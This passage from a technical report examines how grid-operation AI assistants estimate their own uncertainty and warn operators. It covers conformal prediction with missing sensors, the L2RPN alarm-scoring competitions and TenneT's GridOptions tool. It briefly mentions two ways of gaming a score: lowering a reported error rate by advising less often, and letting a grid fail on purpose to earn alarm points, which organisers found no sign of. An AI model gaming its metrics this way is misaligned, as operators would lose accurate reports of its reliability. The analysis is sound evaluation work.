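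| Policy | Advice rate | Errors in the advice given | Total cost, W = 1 | Total cost, W = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advise | 100% | 4.8% | 960 | 960 |
| Withhold in the worst 50 | 95% | 2.9% | 610 | 810 |
| Withhold in those 50 and the 150 | 80% | 2.0% | 520 | 1,320 |
| Never advise | 0% | None | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The policy with the fewest errors has the lowest penalty when W is 1, but a higher penalty than constant advice when W is 5. A developer who reports only the error rate of the advice given can lower that rate by making the assistant give advice less often.

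Choosing W and C is the hard part, because both vary with the situation. C is lower for a switching action that the operator can reverse in five minutes than for disconnecting consumers. W depends on what the operator would do without help. In Lehna and colleagues' simulations, doing nothing nearly always led to grid failure, but a human operator who gets no advice still has a simulator and experience. The grid company would have to set both values for each type of action, and at least W should rise as the deadline approaches.

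### Noise and lack of knowledge

An operator cannot tell from a single probability of error what to do about it. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process or the measurement, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More information reduces only the epistemic kind. In a tutorial on measuring uncertainty, Vischia (2025) lists a further kind, which arises when inputs differ strongly from the training data, and calls it critical for safety. Many researchers count it as epistemic.

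One common way to separate uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to insufficient learning is to train several models and compare them. Suppose that five models predict the loading of a line after a remedial action, each with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If their averages are 89, 90, 90, 90 and 91, the models agree, and nearly all the uncertainty is noise. If the averages are 70, 85, 90, 100 and 105, the overall average is still 90, but the averages have a standard deviation of about 12 points because the models have not learned enough about this situation. The assistant might show the operator a range in the noisy case, but disagreement between models is a reason to withhold the advice or ask for data.

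Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, applies this idea to a controller for local networks, using disagreement between models to decide when a conventional optimisation program should take over. Each model predicts a probability distribution for the controller's future reward. The average variance of these distributions measures noise, and their average squared distance from their common centre measures lack of knowledge. The program takes over when the second measure passes a threshold.

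To set the threshold, Zhang collected situations in which the controller did clearly worse than a reference policy and chose a value that 90% of them exceeded. On a simulated network with 907 buses, the optimiser then took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes. This removed 94.0% of the controller's excess violations of grid limits, relative to the reference, in the critical situations. With a higher threshold, which 80% of the bad situations exceeded, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. Handing over the same share of episodes at random would have removed roughly 62% at best, so selecting episodes by disagreement targeted the more harmful ones. The lower threshold increased takeovers by 14 percentage points but removed only another 6 points of the excess violations.

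An optimiser can take over when the model's output is withheld, even if that happens three-quarters of the time. But an assistant that advised a human operator only 24% of the time would hardly be worth having. The optimiser also needs to know the state of the grid. It can help when conditions are unusual but the readings are right, as in the load surges and solar dropouts that Zhang used to set the threshold, but it would solve the wrong problem if a reading were falsely zero.

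Zhang also compared the ensemble with four standard detectors, which measure how far an input lies from the training data. These simpler detectors recognised unusual episodes almost as well. The area under the detection curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, was 0.967 to 0.977 for them and 0.986 for an ensemble of eleven models. But unusual inputs are not always harmful, and the simpler scores had slightly negative correlations with the reward the controller lost, while the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61. A grid company could use a simpler detector to notice unfamiliar inputs, but would need something better to estimate the p in the cost rule.

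These methods can mistake noise in the input data for lack of knowledge. When Zhang added random errors to the controller's readings, the measure of lack of knowledge rose, because the controller had not seen readings like that in training. An operator therefore cannot tell from a high value alone whether the grid is in a new condition or the meters are bad.

### Networks that count their evidence

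AI4REALNET is working on two other approaches, evidential networks and conformal prediction, which CORDIS lists as the project's methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty. CORDIS also reports that graph neural networks, which follow the layout of the grid, have improved failure prediction. It gives no accuracy figures for any of the three. The project publications it lists include the paper on the failure predictor, but none has "evidential networks" or "conformal prediction" in its title.

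An evidential network produces both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. As *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this avoids the expense of training and running several networks. In the usual version for K possible answers, the network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each answer. Then

S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1),  pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S,  u = K/S

where pₖ is the probability of answer k and u, between 0 and 1, measures the lack of evidence.

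Suppose the two possible answers are "the advice is right" and "the advice is wrong". With 38 units of evidence for right and none for wrong, the probability of error is 1/40, or 2.5%, and u is 0.05. With 19 units for each, the probability of error is 50% and u is again 0.05, because the training data contain many similar cases and half of them went wrong. With no evidence for either, the probability is also 50%, but u is 1. An ordinary classifier would return 50% in the last two cases. The cost rule would withhold the advice in both, but a phone call to a substation has a good chance of helping only when u is high.

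The weakness is that the evidence is an output of the network, and nothing in the formulas makes it fall when a sensor fails. A network never trained on missing readings may output high evidence for an input full of zeros, and evidential networks are known to have trouble with unfamiliar data.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction treats the model as a black box and looks only at its past errors. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) uses the most common version, split conformal prediction. Applied to the forecast of a load, it works like this:

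1. Divide the past cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. For each of the n calibration cases, calculate a score, such as the absolute difference between the forecast and the actual load.
4. Sort the scores and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable share of misses. For 99 cases and δ = 10%, this is the 90th smallest. Say it is 8 megawatts.
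5. Give every new forecast a range of 8 megawatts either way. A forecast of 100 becomes 92 to 108.

If the new case is exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor, though a poor model produces a wide range.

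The assistant can use the values in such a range to test whether a missing reading would change its advice. If the grid is secure for any load below 115 megawatts and the range runs from 92 to 108, the assistant can report that the grid is secure.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases but not necessarily for a particular kind of case, such as stormy evenings or failed sensors. Grid data also fit the assumption of exchangeability poorly, because loads follow seasons and each reading resembles the one before it.

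### Why a missing sensor can break the guarantee

In the earlier example with Hu and colleagues' filter, the standard deviation of a load estimate grew from about 5 megawatts to almost 12 after an hour without readings. A 90% range learned from normal operation extends about 8 megawatts either side of the estimate, and after that hour it would contain the true load only about half the time. If such outages make up 2% of all cases, overall coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, falls only from 90% to 89.2%, which is too small a change to notice. Chang (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, warns against pooling normal operation and outages in this way.

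What an assistant needs is coverage for each pattern of missing inputs. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) writes the requirement as

P(Y ∈ Ĉ(X) | M = m) ≥ 1 − δ for every m

where Y is the true value, Ĉ(X) is the predicted range for the inputs X, and M is the mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are missing. Filling the gaps and then running ordinary conformal prediction can preserve the average guarantee, but it hides the mask, so this stronger requirement may fail.

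There are too many masks to solve this by calibrating separately for each one. Twenty sensors allow more than a million patterns, and most of them have never occurred. Step 4 also needs at least nine calibration cases to return a finite 90% range. With eight, it would need a ninth score that doesn't exist, so the only safe range is infinitely wide. *Beyond Imputation* notes more generally that exact validity for every pattern can make the ranges too wide to be informative. It proposes grouping similar cases using decision trees that include the masks among their inputs.

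Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, artificially create calibration cases that lack the same inputs as the current case. Their method fills the gaps in the calibration data with several plausible values, then hides those inputs in every calibration case. Finally, it weights the cases to correct for the difference between filled and real data. On synthetic and real data sets, its prediction ranges were much narrower than those of standard methods with the same guarantee.

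Hiding inputs suits a grid company well, because its archive contains years of mostly complete readings. If a substation stops sending readings, the software can leave that substation's past readings out, rerun the old forecasts and measure their errors. In the load example, this should widen the range to about 19 megawatts either way, or 81 to 119. The range now includes loads above 115, so the assistant can no longer report that the grid is secure.

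Hiding readings from ordinary days is a fair test only if that is when sensors fail. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the failures are unrelated to the values. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proposes two methods whose proof of coverage for each pattern of missing values needs this assumption. In its simulations, the coverage also held when the failures depended on the data. That is encouraging, but a storm that cuts a communication link while changing the power flows is a severe case of dependence. Fan and colleagues' weighting is meant to handle such dependence, but it can only be as good as the filled-in values, which rest on very few examples for a once-in-a-decade storm.

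### Learned confidence and direct checks

Much of what a learned confidence score has to infer about the data, ordinary software can check directly from time stamps, observability and residuals.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Data age | Readings that have stopped or are late | Fresh readings that are wrong, and clock errors |
| Observability | Too few measurements to determine the state | Wrong values, and poor forecasts used as pseudo-measurements |
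| Residuals | Readings that contradict each other or the model | Errors in critical measurements, readings that are all equally old, and well-planned falsification |
| Learned confidence | Unfamiliar grid conditions and difficult decisions | Bad data that look like a normal grid |

Only the last of these can detect that the assistant faces a situation it can't handle when every reading is correct. Lehna and colleagues' predictor does this, since the agents whose failures it predicts fail even with perfect data. A silent failure like FirstEnergy's in 2003 calls for checking the time stamps instead.

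Observability is a coarse test because the result is only yes or no, and adding enough pseudo-measurements (forecasts or similar substitutes for real readings) will always produce a yes. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) compared estimators on a local network with real measurements for all, half and a quarter of the quantities, and pseudo-measurements for the rest. With fewer real measurements, the typical error of ordinary weighted least squares grew and its errors became more spread out. An assistant should therefore track how much of the estimate is based on real readings, particularly around the lines its advice concerns.

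Sometimes a direct check is enough to calculate p. In the load example, the advice that the grid is secure is wrong if the load exceeds 115 megawatts. Under the filter's assumptions and a flat forecast, the probability that the load exceeds this limit rises above 5% about 35 minutes after the last reading and above 25% after more than four hours. With W = 1 and C = 20, the assistant should stop giving this advice after about 35 minutes. This calculation doesn't require a neural network to estimate its own reliability, but the result depends on the assumed rate at which loads drift.

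Most recommendations have no such formula, and a practical approach is to use the direct checks to choose which error rate applies. To estimate each rate, the company replays its archive with a given substation hidden and counts how often the assistant's advice is worse than it would have been with full data. This can produce figures like the 2% and 8% used earlier, but it takes many replays. Eight errors in 100 replays are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 15%, too wide a range to tell whether p is above a threshold of 5%. Eighty errors in 1,000 narrow the range to between about 6.5% and 10%. Neighbouring time steps are too similar to count as separate replays.

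Records from live operation are harder to use. Chang points out that when a sensor is down, the value needed to score a forecast may never arrive. If the company drops these forecasts from its statistics, the assistant's record will consist mostly of the easy cases. Chang proposes keeping every forecast in a ledger, grouping the forecasts by how long the outage had lasted when the software issued them, and counting how many in each group could be scored and how many of those were right. The method then calculates bounds on each group's coverage, which remain valid as new results come in. For a grid assistant, the group with the longest outages would probably have the fewest scores and the widest bounds. Until enough results accumulate in that group, the company has little basis for putting p below the threshold.

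## A competition for agents that call the operator in time

An assistant that withholds its advice leaves the problem with the operator, who needs time to study it. A call for help ten minutes before a blackout comes too late, and operators will soon ignore an assistant that calls every hour. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that scored agents on this trade-off while they ran a simulated grid.

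RTE had organised such competitions since 2019 under the name Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, explains that the earlier rounds had produced agents that were better at keeping the grid running but still far from perfect, so operators would not trust them to act alone. The 100 participants in the 2021 round therefore had to build agents that also warned the operator when they predicted that they would fail.

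The agents received the complete state of the grid at every step, so their warnings were low-confidence alarms. The competition therefore did not test inaccuracy alarms.

### The grid, the opponent and the score

In Grid2Op, the agents ran about a third of a standard 118-bus test grid, on which renewables supplied up to 20% of the energy. Every five minutes an agent could switch a line, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change production. Roughly once a day, an opponent program disconnected one of ten vulnerable lines for two to eight hours, and it was more likely to choose heavily loaded lines. The disconnections happened at the same times for every entrant, but not always on the same lines.

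The organisers tested each agent on 24 scenarios, each a week long, and combined two scores:

total = 0.7 × operation score + 0.3 × alarm score

The operation score reflects the cost of running the grid and ranges from −100 to 100. The alarm score ranges from −200 to 100. An agent that completes the week receives 100 alarm points no matter how many alarms it sent, because the organisers wanted the best score to go to agents that avoid failure. An agent that fails without a valid alarm receives −200. If it fails after a valid alarm, the score depends on when the agent sent the alarm and which of three areas of the grid it named. The area gives the operator a rough idea of where to look.

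### The attention budget

Marot and colleagues wanted to discourage assistants from sending so many alarms that the operator cannot deal with them. They also wanted to discourage assistants from staying silent for so long that the operator stops following the grid and does not know what has gone wrong, or where, when the call comes.

The competition modelled the operator's attention as a budget capped at 3. Each alarm subtracts 1, and every five-minute step without an alarm adds 1.5/288, or 1.5 per day. An agent cannot send an alarm when the budget is below 1. With a full budget, it can send three in a row but must then wait about 16 hours to send another.

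The budget is a crude model of a person. In their earlier design for an assistant, Marot and colleagues argued that messages should be few and should depend on what the operator is doing. The budget keeps messages few, but it refills at the same rate on a quiet night and during a storm. A useful alarm also uses up as much of the budget as a useless one, although the competition paper assumes that relevant warnings build trust and irrelevant ones erode it.

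The simulated operator never acts, so an alarm has no effect on the run, and the agent continues alone until the week ends or the grid fails. The competition therefore measured whether the agent called at a useful time. It did not measure whether a person could then have saved the grid, which depends on how operators react to advice.

### When an alarm counts

The organisers judged that an operator should ideally have 35 minutes' notice, enough for a more complex study and an informed decision. They accepted alarms sent between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, because a later alarm leaves no time for a study and an earlier one is too vague to act on. If an agent sent several valid alarms, only the best one counted.

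For a valid alarm sent t minutes before the failure, the paper prints this formula:

S = 100 × (1 − |35 − t|/25) × F

F is 1 if the alarm named the area where the cascade began and 0.67 if it did not. An alarm sent 20 minutes ahead that names the wrong area is 15 minutes off the ideal, so it should score 100 × (1 − 15/25) × 0.67, or about 27 points.

The winning agent sent an alarm 20 minutes before a failure in one of the January scenarios, and the paper's results table gives it 42.7 points. The printed formula cannot produce that number, since the right area would have earned 40. Squaring the relative distance from the ideal does produce it:

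100 × (1 − (15/25)²) × 2/3 = 42.7

The squared version also reproduces every other score for a valid alarm in the table. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, the general alarm-scoring program in Grid2Op, also squares the distance, but it halves the score for a wrong area instead of cutting it by a third. The organisers almost certainly scored the competition with the squared version, and the formula in the paper is a misprint or a simplification.

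The squared version penalizes small timing errors less, but the score still drops sharply at the edges of the window. The timing score is zero at exactly 10 or 60 minutes, and RTE's program treats a zero as no valid alarm. An alarm for the wrong area scores 24 points if raised 15 minutes ahead, but −200 if raised one step later.

### How the best two agents did

The winning entry, xd_silly, scored 57.5 in total. The runner-up, SupremaciaChina, scored 47.6, and alarms accounted for about 6 points of the 10-point gap. Each agent failed in 8 of the 24 scenarios. The table sorts the two agents' 16 failures by how long before the failure the best alarm came.

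| Minutes before failure | Winner's failures | Runner-up's failures | Printed formula, wrong area | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 1 | −200 | −200 |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 56 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 | 54 | 64 |
| 35 | 2 | 0 | 67 | 66.7 and 100 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 27 | 42.7 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 24 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | −200 | −200 |

The winner gave a valid alarm in five of its eight failures and the runner-up in four of eight. With so few cases, the winner's true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%, so one extra alarm is no evidence that it warns better.

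Both agents sent an alarm before every failure. Six of the seven alarms that did not count came ten minutes before the failure, often because the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line shortly before the grid collapsed. The agent may have had nothing to warn about until the line was lost.

The agents were much worse at locating the trouble. Only one of the nine valid alarms, the one that scored 100, earned full marks for its area. Picking one of the three areas at random would have been right about three times in nine. The other eight scores all fit the lower factor, which RTE's program gives to an alarm that names the wrong area or several areas, so a few of the eight may have included the right one. Even so, an operator who looked only where the alarm indicated would usually have started in the wrong place, with perhaps half an hour left.

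Without its valid alarms, either agent would have had an average alarm score of zero, because its eight failures at −200 would have cancelled its 16 completed weeks at 100. The scores in the table average 55 for the winner and 41 for the runner-up. The official leaderboard lists 52 and 31, so it probably comes from a slightly different run or calculation.

### Most alarms preceded no failure

The winner sent 0.63 alarms per day on average and the runner-up 0.78, about half of what the budget allowed. Over all the days each agent kept the grid running, that is roughly 83 alarms for the winner and 106 for the runner-up. Each agent failed eight times. An operator who stopped other work for each of the winner's alarms would have done so about ten times per failure.

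Some of those alarms were probably reasonable, because an agent can be close to its limits, warn the operator and then recover. But every completed week earned the full 100 points, so the scores did not distinguish these alarms from false ones, and only the budget limited how often agents raised alarms.

Despite a low average, the budget still ran out at a bad moment. The runner-up had less than 1 unit, too little for another alarm, for 10% of its time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In the same January scenario, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before its failure and then had no budget left. It made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its usual layout, and the run ended on the third day. The winner got through the same evening with four actions and lasted until 95 minutes before the end of the week, with enough budget left for its alarm.

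The difference comes partly from how the agents decided to call. The winner's program searched for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the most promising ones. It raised an alarm only if it found no sequence that would relieve an existing overload. The runner-up's program chose one action at a time and responded more readily to any overload. It also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be and could trigger one if its estimate exceeded 70%. In validation tests this model improved the alarm score by a few points.

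In two other scenarios, both agents sent their last alarms close to the ideal time, but Marot and colleagues suspect that the agents would have sent more if their alarm budgets had not run out. They conclude that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet, mainly because the alarms were too imprecise in time and place and the agents took too little account of the operator's limited attention. They found no sign that an agent had let the grid fail on purpose to benefit from an earlier alarm.

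### Why capable agents are harder to warn about

Marot and colleagues then ran their own experiments with simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios. They attached each rule to two agents, one that never acted and one that simulated many possible actions and applied the best. Neither agent completed any scenario, so each rule had 24 failures to predict for each agent.

The first rule sends an alarm when at least one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The second also simulates the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and sends an alarm if the resulting overload would exceed a threshold and there has been no alarm for some time.

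| Alarm rule | Passive agent | Active agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The improved rule caught all but three of the passive agent's failures. If one line is out, another is overloaded and nobody acts, the grid will probably fail, so the rule needs little information beyond the state of the grid.

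An overload is a weaker sign of failure when the agent is active. Suppose that 100 overloads occur and a passive agent would fail after 90 of them. An alarm at every overload is then right 90% of the time. If an active agent can solve 80 of those 90, the same alarm is right only 10% of the time, and the 90 needless alarms use up the budget. The remaining failures are also the difficult ones, in which the grid collapses suddenly or the agent's own actions have caused the problem. A good alarm for an active agent therefore has to predict what the agent will be able to do.

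A company that improves its agent therefore cannot assume that its old alarm rule still works. The new agent may fail less often, but a larger share of its failures may come without a useful warning. Marot and colleagues expected learned alarms to do better than rules here. Lehna and colleagues' failure predictor, which takes into account the type of agent in charge, was a step toward such alarms.

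### Alerts that name a line

For the 2023 competition, the organisers introduced a different message, the alert, which names a line whose failure the agent may not be able to handle. The agent no longer has to guess when the opponent will attack, which was hopeless for the sudden collapses of 2021. Operators already think this way when they run contingency analysis, but the alert also accounts for what the agent could do after the failure.

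RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* scores the agent each time the opponent disconnects a line, based on whether the agent had sent an alert for that line beforehand and whether the grid survives the next hour.

| After the line is lost | Alert sent | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| The grid fails within the hour | +2 | −10 |

Let p be the probability that the grid fails within the hour if the line is lost. An alert has an expected score of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and silence has −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p. The alert is the better choice when

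3p − 1 > 1 − 11p, that is, when p > 1/7

An agent should thus send an alert once the risk exceeds about 14%. At a risk of 5%, an alert would score −0.85 on average and silence would score 0.45. At 20%, an alert would score −0.4 and silence −1.2. Unlike the 2021 rules, this scheme penalizes a needless alert even when the agent completes the week, if the opponent attacks the line the alert concerns.

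The alert carries no penalty if the opponent never attacks the line, because this reward has no attention budget. The example agent that RTE (2023) supplies with Grid2Op limits its own alerts. It simulates the loss of each line in turn, ranks the lines by how many overloads would follow, and sends alerts only for the worst 30%, provided some line would reach at least 99% of its limit. With 22 such lines, that allows up to six alerts at once, and the agent draws up a new list every five minutes. An operator could use these alerts in a table on a screen, but not if each one interrupted other work.

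The official scoring program (RTE, 2023) gave operation a weight of 60%, alerts 25% and the use of renewable energy 15%. The alert score decided the winner. Artelys, the software company that won, scored 64.96 overall and the runner-up 64.11, according to Artelys' white paper *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). The runner-up was slightly better at operation and much better at using renewables, but Artelys scored 61 on alerts and the runner-up 49. Without the alert score, and with the other weights kept in proportion, the runner-up would have won by 69.2 to 66.2.

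A second track in 2023 came closer to the problem of an inaccurate picture of the grid, because the organisers moved agents to a more realistic simulator that the entrants did not know. The combined operation and renewables score of Artelys' agent fell from 66.2 to 61.7, then rose to 63.3 after retraining. The organisers did not score alerts in this track, so the results don't show whether an agent that had learned its own limits on one simulator would still judge them correctly on another. A grid company would need to know this before moving an assistant into a control room.

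### Newer results

The 2026 AI4REALNET challenge dropped warnings from the score. According to Krame Kadurha and colleagues, 80% of the score came from operation and 20% from the use of low-carbon energy. An agent could therefore score well without ever warning anyone that it was in trouble, although AI4REALNET (2026) lists an alarm function as part of the assistant the project is building.

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also used learned models to predict survival, but their aim was to rank possible actions by whether the grid would survive further line losses over the next 3 to 17 hours. The area under the detection curve was only 0.57 to 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. Lehna and colleagues' predictor did much better, but it predicted at most 25 minutes ahead and compared different situations. Ranking several actions in the same situation is harder because the states that follow may differ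 very little. Together, the results suggest that a learned warning is more realistic for the next half hour than for the rest of the day.

The controller they entered already runs a simulation that could trigger an alarm. When a line is overloaded, the controller simulates its chosen action for eight steps, or 40 minutes, and checks whether the grid survives. If the grid fails, the controller looks for an action that keeps it running longer. If no action keeps it running for the full 40 minutes, the controller could call the operator, giving close to the 35 minutes' notice that the 2021 organisers considered ideal. Such an alarm would sometimes be needless, because the simulation assumes that the controller does nothing after its first action. It would also miss failures caused by unexpected outages, which the simulation leaves out.

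### If some of the measurements were missing

All these warnings depend on readings that the agent assumes are correct. The winner of the 2021 competition called the operator when it could not relieve an overload. If the meter on the overloaded line had falsely read zero, the agent might not have called until the line tripped. If a meter had read too high, the agent could have used up a third of a full budget on an overload that did not exist.

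Researchers could add inaccuracy alarms to such a competition. The tutorial for Grid2Op mentions that the simulator can also model incomplete or noisy observations.

The scoring would have to change as well. The 2021 rules score alarms by how long before a blackout they come, but most data failures do not lead to a blackout. If a substation stops sending data for four hours and the grid stays healthy, an agent that completes the week gets 100 points whether it reported the gap or ignored it. If the grid fails half an hour after the agent raises an inaccuracy alarm, the agent earns points even if the missing data did not contribute to the failure. The 2023 rules are no better suited. They give zero for any blackout without an attack in the preceding hour, so an agent that brought down the grid by acting on a false reading could lose no alert points.

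A fairer test would compare the agent's recommendations on true and degraded readings. The organisers could run the same agent on both, because the simulator holds the true state of the grid. An inaccuracy alarm would count as correct if the degraded data led to a clearly worse recommendation, and as needless if the recommendation stayed the same. The organisers would time the alarm from the moment the data failed. The substation with the missing readings may be far from the line in danger, so the alarm would name that substation to show the operator whom to phone.

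It is harder to decide whether an inaccuracy alarm should count against the attention budget. Such an alarm interrupts the operator as much as any other. If it did not count, a faulty sensor that kept dropping out could trigger dozens of messages a day, and developers could avoid the budget by relabelling low-confidence alarms as data problems.

But a strict budget could stop the assistant from sending alarms when its data are worst. Suppose that a storm cuts off data from three substations, at 17:00, 17:20 and 17:40, and that the assistant starts with a full budget of 3. Three inaccuracy alarms would use up nearly all of it, and the assistant could not send another alarm of any kind until about nine the next morning. If it then stopped receiving data from a fourth substation or failed to relieve an overload, it could not alert the operator, just as FirstEnergy's alarms failed to alert its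 operators in 2003.

The best compromise is probably to deduct units from the budget only when the assistant interrupts the operator. A permanent display of which parts of the grid the assistant can currently assess demands no immediate response, so it need not use any units. The assistant would use units for an alarm when the missing data could change its recommendation, and would combine data losses with a common cause into one message. In the storm, it would send one alarm at 17:00 and update it twice, which leaves 2 units for the evening. An empty budget should count against the assistant in a test, but should never stop it from reporting that it can no longer judge the state of the grid.

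## Showing operators options, uncertainty and consequences

After an alarm, the display has to help the operator decide what to do. GridOptions, a tool in TenneT's Dutch control room, presents several plans for relieving congestion and leaves the choice to the operator. Its developers have published its method and a study with its users. The tool gives single values without the ranges that operators also need when data are poor.

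### How GridOptions finds its plans

TenneT uses GridOptions on part of its 110-kilovolt grid, in an area where cheap land has attracted many solar parks and the lines have little spare capacity. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload anything. The tool searches for ways to avoid overloads by reconfiguring substations, which is much cheaper than paying producers to change their output. A substation often has two busbars, heavy conductors that its lines connect to, which are joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the substation in two and sends power along different lines.

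The number of combinations grows quickly. For a TenneT case with seven substations, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022), in *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, counted about 200 ways to reconfigure one substation, 15,000 ways to reconfigure two and 600,000 ways to reconfigure three. At one second per calculation, checking all the three-substation cases would take a week. GridOptions covers nine substations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it arrives at a list that a person can read:

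1. **Calculate the flows.** The program uses the fast DC model to calculate flows for every permitted configuration and every time step of the day, both with everything in service and after each possible single failure. It leaves out configurations with more than three open couplers and those in which one failure would cut off part of the grid.
2. **Keep the durable configurations.** It discards configurations that would exceed a limit at a given time and prefers those that stay usable for many hours.
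3. **Build plans for the whole day.** A plan assigns a configuration to each time step. The program gives every step from one configuration to the next a cost and finds the cheapest path through the day. It repeats this with many random weightings of the objectives.
4. **Select 20 to 30 plans.** It groups the plans by the substations they use. From each group it picks the best plan for each objective, the plan with the best average and a few that change the grid least often.
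5. **Check the selection.** The simulator that TenneT uses in daily operation recalculates these plans with the full AC equations.

Two of the five objectives concern security: line loading with everything in service and line loading after a failure. The other three concern simplicity: how often the configuration changes during the day, how many couplers are open, and how much switching each change requires.

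These objectives conflict, as three invented plans show.

| Plan | Highest loading after a failure | Switching operations |
|---|---|---|
| A: keep the normal configuration | 98% | 0 |
| B: reconfigure one substation | 90% | 2 |
| C: reconfigure three substations | 87% | 6 |

Let λ be the number of percentage points of loading that an operator would accept to avoid one switching operation. The plans score 98, 90 + 2λ and 87 + 6λ, and the lowest score is best. Plan C is best if λ is below 0.75, plan B if it is between 0.75 and 4, and plan A if it is above 4. A program that recommended a single plan would have to fix λ in advance. If it shows all three, the operator can take into account information the program lacks, such as a crew already working at one of the substations.

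The main table in GridOptions shows each plan's highest loading for every hour, with and without a failure. It also shows how many substations to reconfigure and how many couplers to open. Yellow and red mark values above warning thresholds. Operators can open a plan to see the results for each line and the exact switch positions. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe a day when a failure would have caused overloads in many hours under the normal configuration, but in only one time step under an alternative plan. Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%.

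The first version of TenneT's tool, however, used a fixed shortlist of plans and recalculated only the loadings with each day's forecast. The full search took too long to run daily, and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. Developers run the full search on past days and discuss new plans with operators before updating the list, perhaps once a month. The best plan for an unusual day may therefore not be on the list.

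Operators' objections can also improve the search for grid configurations. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) asked operators whether they would use proposed configurations and, if not, why. The team then turned the answers into rules for the search program. Researchers could ask the same questions about configurations that depend on a substation without telemetry.

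### Evidence for and against each option

GridOptions follows an approach called evaluative AI, which Miller (2023) proposed in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. Most decision aids give a recommendation and then explain it. The user can only accept or reject the recommendation, and many users barely read the explanation, so some follow bad advice and others ignore good advice. An evaluative system may narrow down the options, but it then gives evidence for and against any option the user wants to examine. Miller wants people to rely on this evidence instead of on a recommendation.

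GridOptions only partly fits this description. Operators can choose which plans to examine and compare their drawbacks, but Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that operators cannot yet enter their own plans for comparison. They also suggest that the tool could alert operators when it proposes an action they have not seen before. Other assistants have more influence over the choice. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) demonstrates a program that ranks possible switching actions in under a second, and the operator tests them in a simulation before choosing.

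Experiments have produced mixed results on whether evaluative AI improves decisions. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people were more accurate with it than with ordinary recommendations. They followed wrong advice less often but rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In that experiment, 375 participants each judged four people, estimating the probability that each person earned more than the median income from 20 characteristics such as age and education. The advice came from a simple statistical model that was right in 15 of 20 cases.

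Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the person earned more and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Help provided | Average Brier score | Average time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 seconds |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 seconds |
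| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 seconds |
| Evidence behind buttons (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 seconds |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who received evidence took significantly longer than those who received only a recommendation or no help. In the evaluative group, 63% opened all the evidence every time. The earlier experiment displayed some evidence without a click, which may help explain its better result. For a control room, this suggests putting the decisive facts on the first screen and only the supporting detail behind buttons.

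The participants were members of the public judging strangers' incomes, and the model was barely more accurate than they were. Grid operators know their subject far better, and GridOptions can calculate flows they couldn't work out by hand. The experiments therefore leave open whether operators would benefit, but they show that replacing a recommendation with evidence doesn't automatically improve decisions.

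### Eight operators try the tool

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a control-room study with all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators at TenneT. The researchers asked each operator about their trust in AI, then gave them 11 small tasks to do with the tool. For each task, the researchers recorded whether the operator completed it alone, completed it with help or failed.

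None of the eight operators failed a task. Four needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings at the end, and two needed help more often. In a second round, three of them worked freely on a few larger tasks while the researchers recorded what they did, and also filled in standard questionnaires about workload and ease of use.

| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
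| Success in the 11 tasks | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools (higher is more) | 8 | 69 |
| Ease of use | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |
| Similarity between operators' steps | 3 | 99 |

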